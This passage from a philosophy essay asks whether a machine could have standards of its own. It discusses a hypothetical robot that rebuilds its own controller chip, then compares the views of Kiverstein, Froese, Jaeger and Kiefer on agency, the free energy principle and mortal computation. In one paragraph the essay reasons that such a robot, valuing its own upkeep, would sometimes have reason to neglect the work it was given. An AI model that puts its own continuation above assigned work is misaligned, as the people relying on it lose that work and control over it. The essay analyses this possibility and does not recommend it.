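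### A machine that rebuilds its controller

One can test the rejoinder by imagining a machine that meets its condition. Suppose a robot has a rule for keeping its battery above 30 percent, and the rule is stored on a chip that wears out after about a year. The robot collects scrap, melts it down and makes a new chip in a small workshop, then copies the rule onto it. It makes its arms, sensors, solar panels and workshop tools in the same way. If the battery stays too low for too long, the workshop stops, the chip fails and the robot falls apart.

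Such a machine would have closure, because each of its lasting parts would depend on other parts that the machine also makes. The chip with the 30 percent rule would exist because earlier chips with that rule had kept the workshop running. Mossio and Bich explain a ribosome in the same way. If somebody changed the rule to 2 percent, the machine would soon stop making chips, so the new rule would be a mistake for the machine, whatever anyone wanted. Anyone who accepts the rejoinder should accept that the machine has a standard of its own, at least in the sense that a bacterium has one.

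Less ambitious versions would fall short. A robot that copied its rule onto factory-made chips would preserve only a pattern, like the self-copying programs in Avida. If the robot made its own chips in a workshop that people repaired, its closure would depend on those people, who could abandon the robot without harming themselves.

Even the complete machine's goals wouldn't all be its own. Suppose its first designer also instructed it to stack stones, and the machine copied that instruction onto every new chip, even though it would last longer without it. By the standard of self-maintenance, this goal would still belong to the designer, or to nobody. Almost everything people want robots to do likewise does nothing to keep the robot going, so a useful robot with its own standard would sometimes have reason to neglect its work unless that work were tied to its upkeep.

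The robot's chip could run an ordinary deterministic program, so the example doesn't require chance or an uncomputable process. Nobody can build such a robot today, because making even one modern chip takes a network of specialised factories. A simpler controller might be much easier to make.

### What would be enough

Proposals about what would give a machine its own standard differ mainly in how much of its physical construction they think matters.

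Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, require the least of a machine. They want to avoid the difficult task of building a robot with a metabolism, and hope that self-sustaining habits of the kind enactivists describe would be enough. They model these habits with the free energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which describes a living thing as something that stays in the states where one would expect to find it. A fish is usually in water, so being on land is a surprising state for it. If a state has probability p, its surprise is −ln p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and 6.9 when p is one in a thousand. An organism can't calculate its surprise directly. According to the theory, it reduces free energy, a related quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. Keramati and Gutkin note that the drive in their model can also be treated as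 a measure of surprise.

The difficulty is that the principle also applies to pendulums. Two pendulums on the same beam can synchronise, and the mathematics can describe each one as predicting the other. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore also require an agent to choose among possible sequences of actions by the free energy it expects from each. Such an agent tries both to reach the states it prefers and to learn about its surroundings. Their example is a simulated bacterium that swims on when it expects a preferred chemical ahead, and tumbles when it expects to learn more by doing so.

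They admit that most such programs choose from a list of actions the programmer has specified, which leaves out the hard part of relevance selection. Aguilera and colleagues also object on mathematical grounds, arguing that the principle holds only when a system and its surroundings influence each other symmetrically, whereas an agent in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense must be able to change the terms of the interaction. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that a model may be useful even if it fits its subject only approximately. That is true, but if the model leaves out something that agents need, a program's fit with the model is no evidence that the program is an agent.

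Tom Froese, one of the three, and Shigeru Taguchi had argued in 2019 that a simulated agent doesn't exist as a result of its own activity, which is close to Nave's point. They also objected that in a fully deterministic simulation, meaning can make no difference to what the agent does, so some indeterminacy is necessary. This is one of the few objections in the debate that depend on determinism, but it has the same problem as the earlier ones. In the homeostatic example, the energy deficit determines whether the agent eats or drinks, and it does so because the rule is reliable.

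Jaeger accepts that a program can simulate autopoiesis, but argues that no algorithm on a digital computer could be an agent, even in a robot's body. Engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different hardware, but in a cell, the genes specify the enzymes that read them, so the equivalent of software makes the hardware it runs on. To match this, an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals. Jaeger thinks this would take a new kind of computing and far more adaptable materials, and that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biology laboratory.

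The Venter team's bacterium supports half of this argument. The team could store the genes as a file, so some separation of software from hardware is possible in living things. But the team needed a living cell to read the genes, and the file alone could not have built one. The imaginary robot's rule is similarly useless without a workshop. Jaeger could still object that the robot's program would run equally well on another robot. It isn't obvious why that should count against the robot, since the bacterium's genes also worked in a cell of another species.

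Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, thinks that even a machine with homeostatic goals lacks real motivation if its mind is a digital program. He builds on mortal computation, an idea the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton named in 2022. Ordinary software is "immortal" because another computer can run it if the first one breaks. Hinton was looking for ways to save energy, and he imagined neural networks that learn to use the physical peculiarities of a particular analog chip. Such a network's settings would be of little use on any other chip, so what it had learned would be lost when its chip failed.

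Kiefer emphasizes that body and mind would no longer be separate. A digital chip ignores small voltage fluctuations so that a 1 stays a 1. In the agent he has in mind, hardware fluctuations would themselves be the agent's uncertainty about the world and its openness to new goals. He regards this physical variability as the source of motivation in living things, and compares life to a fire that spreads by itself once started.

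Kiefer's most interesting argument is about self-revision. A program might be able to rewrite its own reward function, but it would use its existing reward function to decide whether to do so. There is always some fixed code at the lowest level that the program has no motive to change. Kiefer considers the objection that genes fix our basic drives in the same way. He replies that organisms can alter even deep parts of their control systems, as when people overcome an innate fear or change their habits through years of meditation, and that no level is in principle beyond change.

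Animals are more flexible than most programs, but the laws of chemistry are fixed for an animal, just as a processor's instructions are for a program. Both can support higher levels that change a great deal. Kiefer's appeal to fluctuations doesn't explain why an agent would adopt one new goal rather than another. If the fluctuations alone decided, the choice would be no more the agent's own than the vacuum's choice of rooms by radioactive decay. Mortality isn't enough either. A sandcastle is unique and can't be reloaded, but it does nothing to stay up. An analog chip could also have a great deal to lose and no way of protecting it.

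None of these positions excludes every artificial system:

| Position | What it requires | Conventional digital machines | Other artificial systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiverstein and colleagues | self-sustaining habits and a choice among actions | may qualify | may qualify |
| Nave | activity that rebuilds the system's own decaying parts | excluded as people now build them | may qualify |
| Jaeger | an algorithm that makes its own hardware, with no strict separation between them | excluded | may qualify, most likely as laboratory-made life |
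| Kiefer | hardware whose physical fluctuations are part of its thinking | excluded | may qualify |

Jaeger says machines can't be agents, but he defines a machine as something that carries out an algorithm for a purpose someone else gave it. Under that definition, an artificial cell that set its own goals wouldn't be a machine, even if engineers had built every molecule of it. The real disagreement is about the robot that rebuilds itself under the control of a digital chip. It seems to meet Nave's condition, but Kiefer would exclude it because of the chip, and Jaeger probably would too. The argument from self-maintenance gives them no reason to exclude it, since the chip wears out and the robot can replace it only if it finds enough energy.
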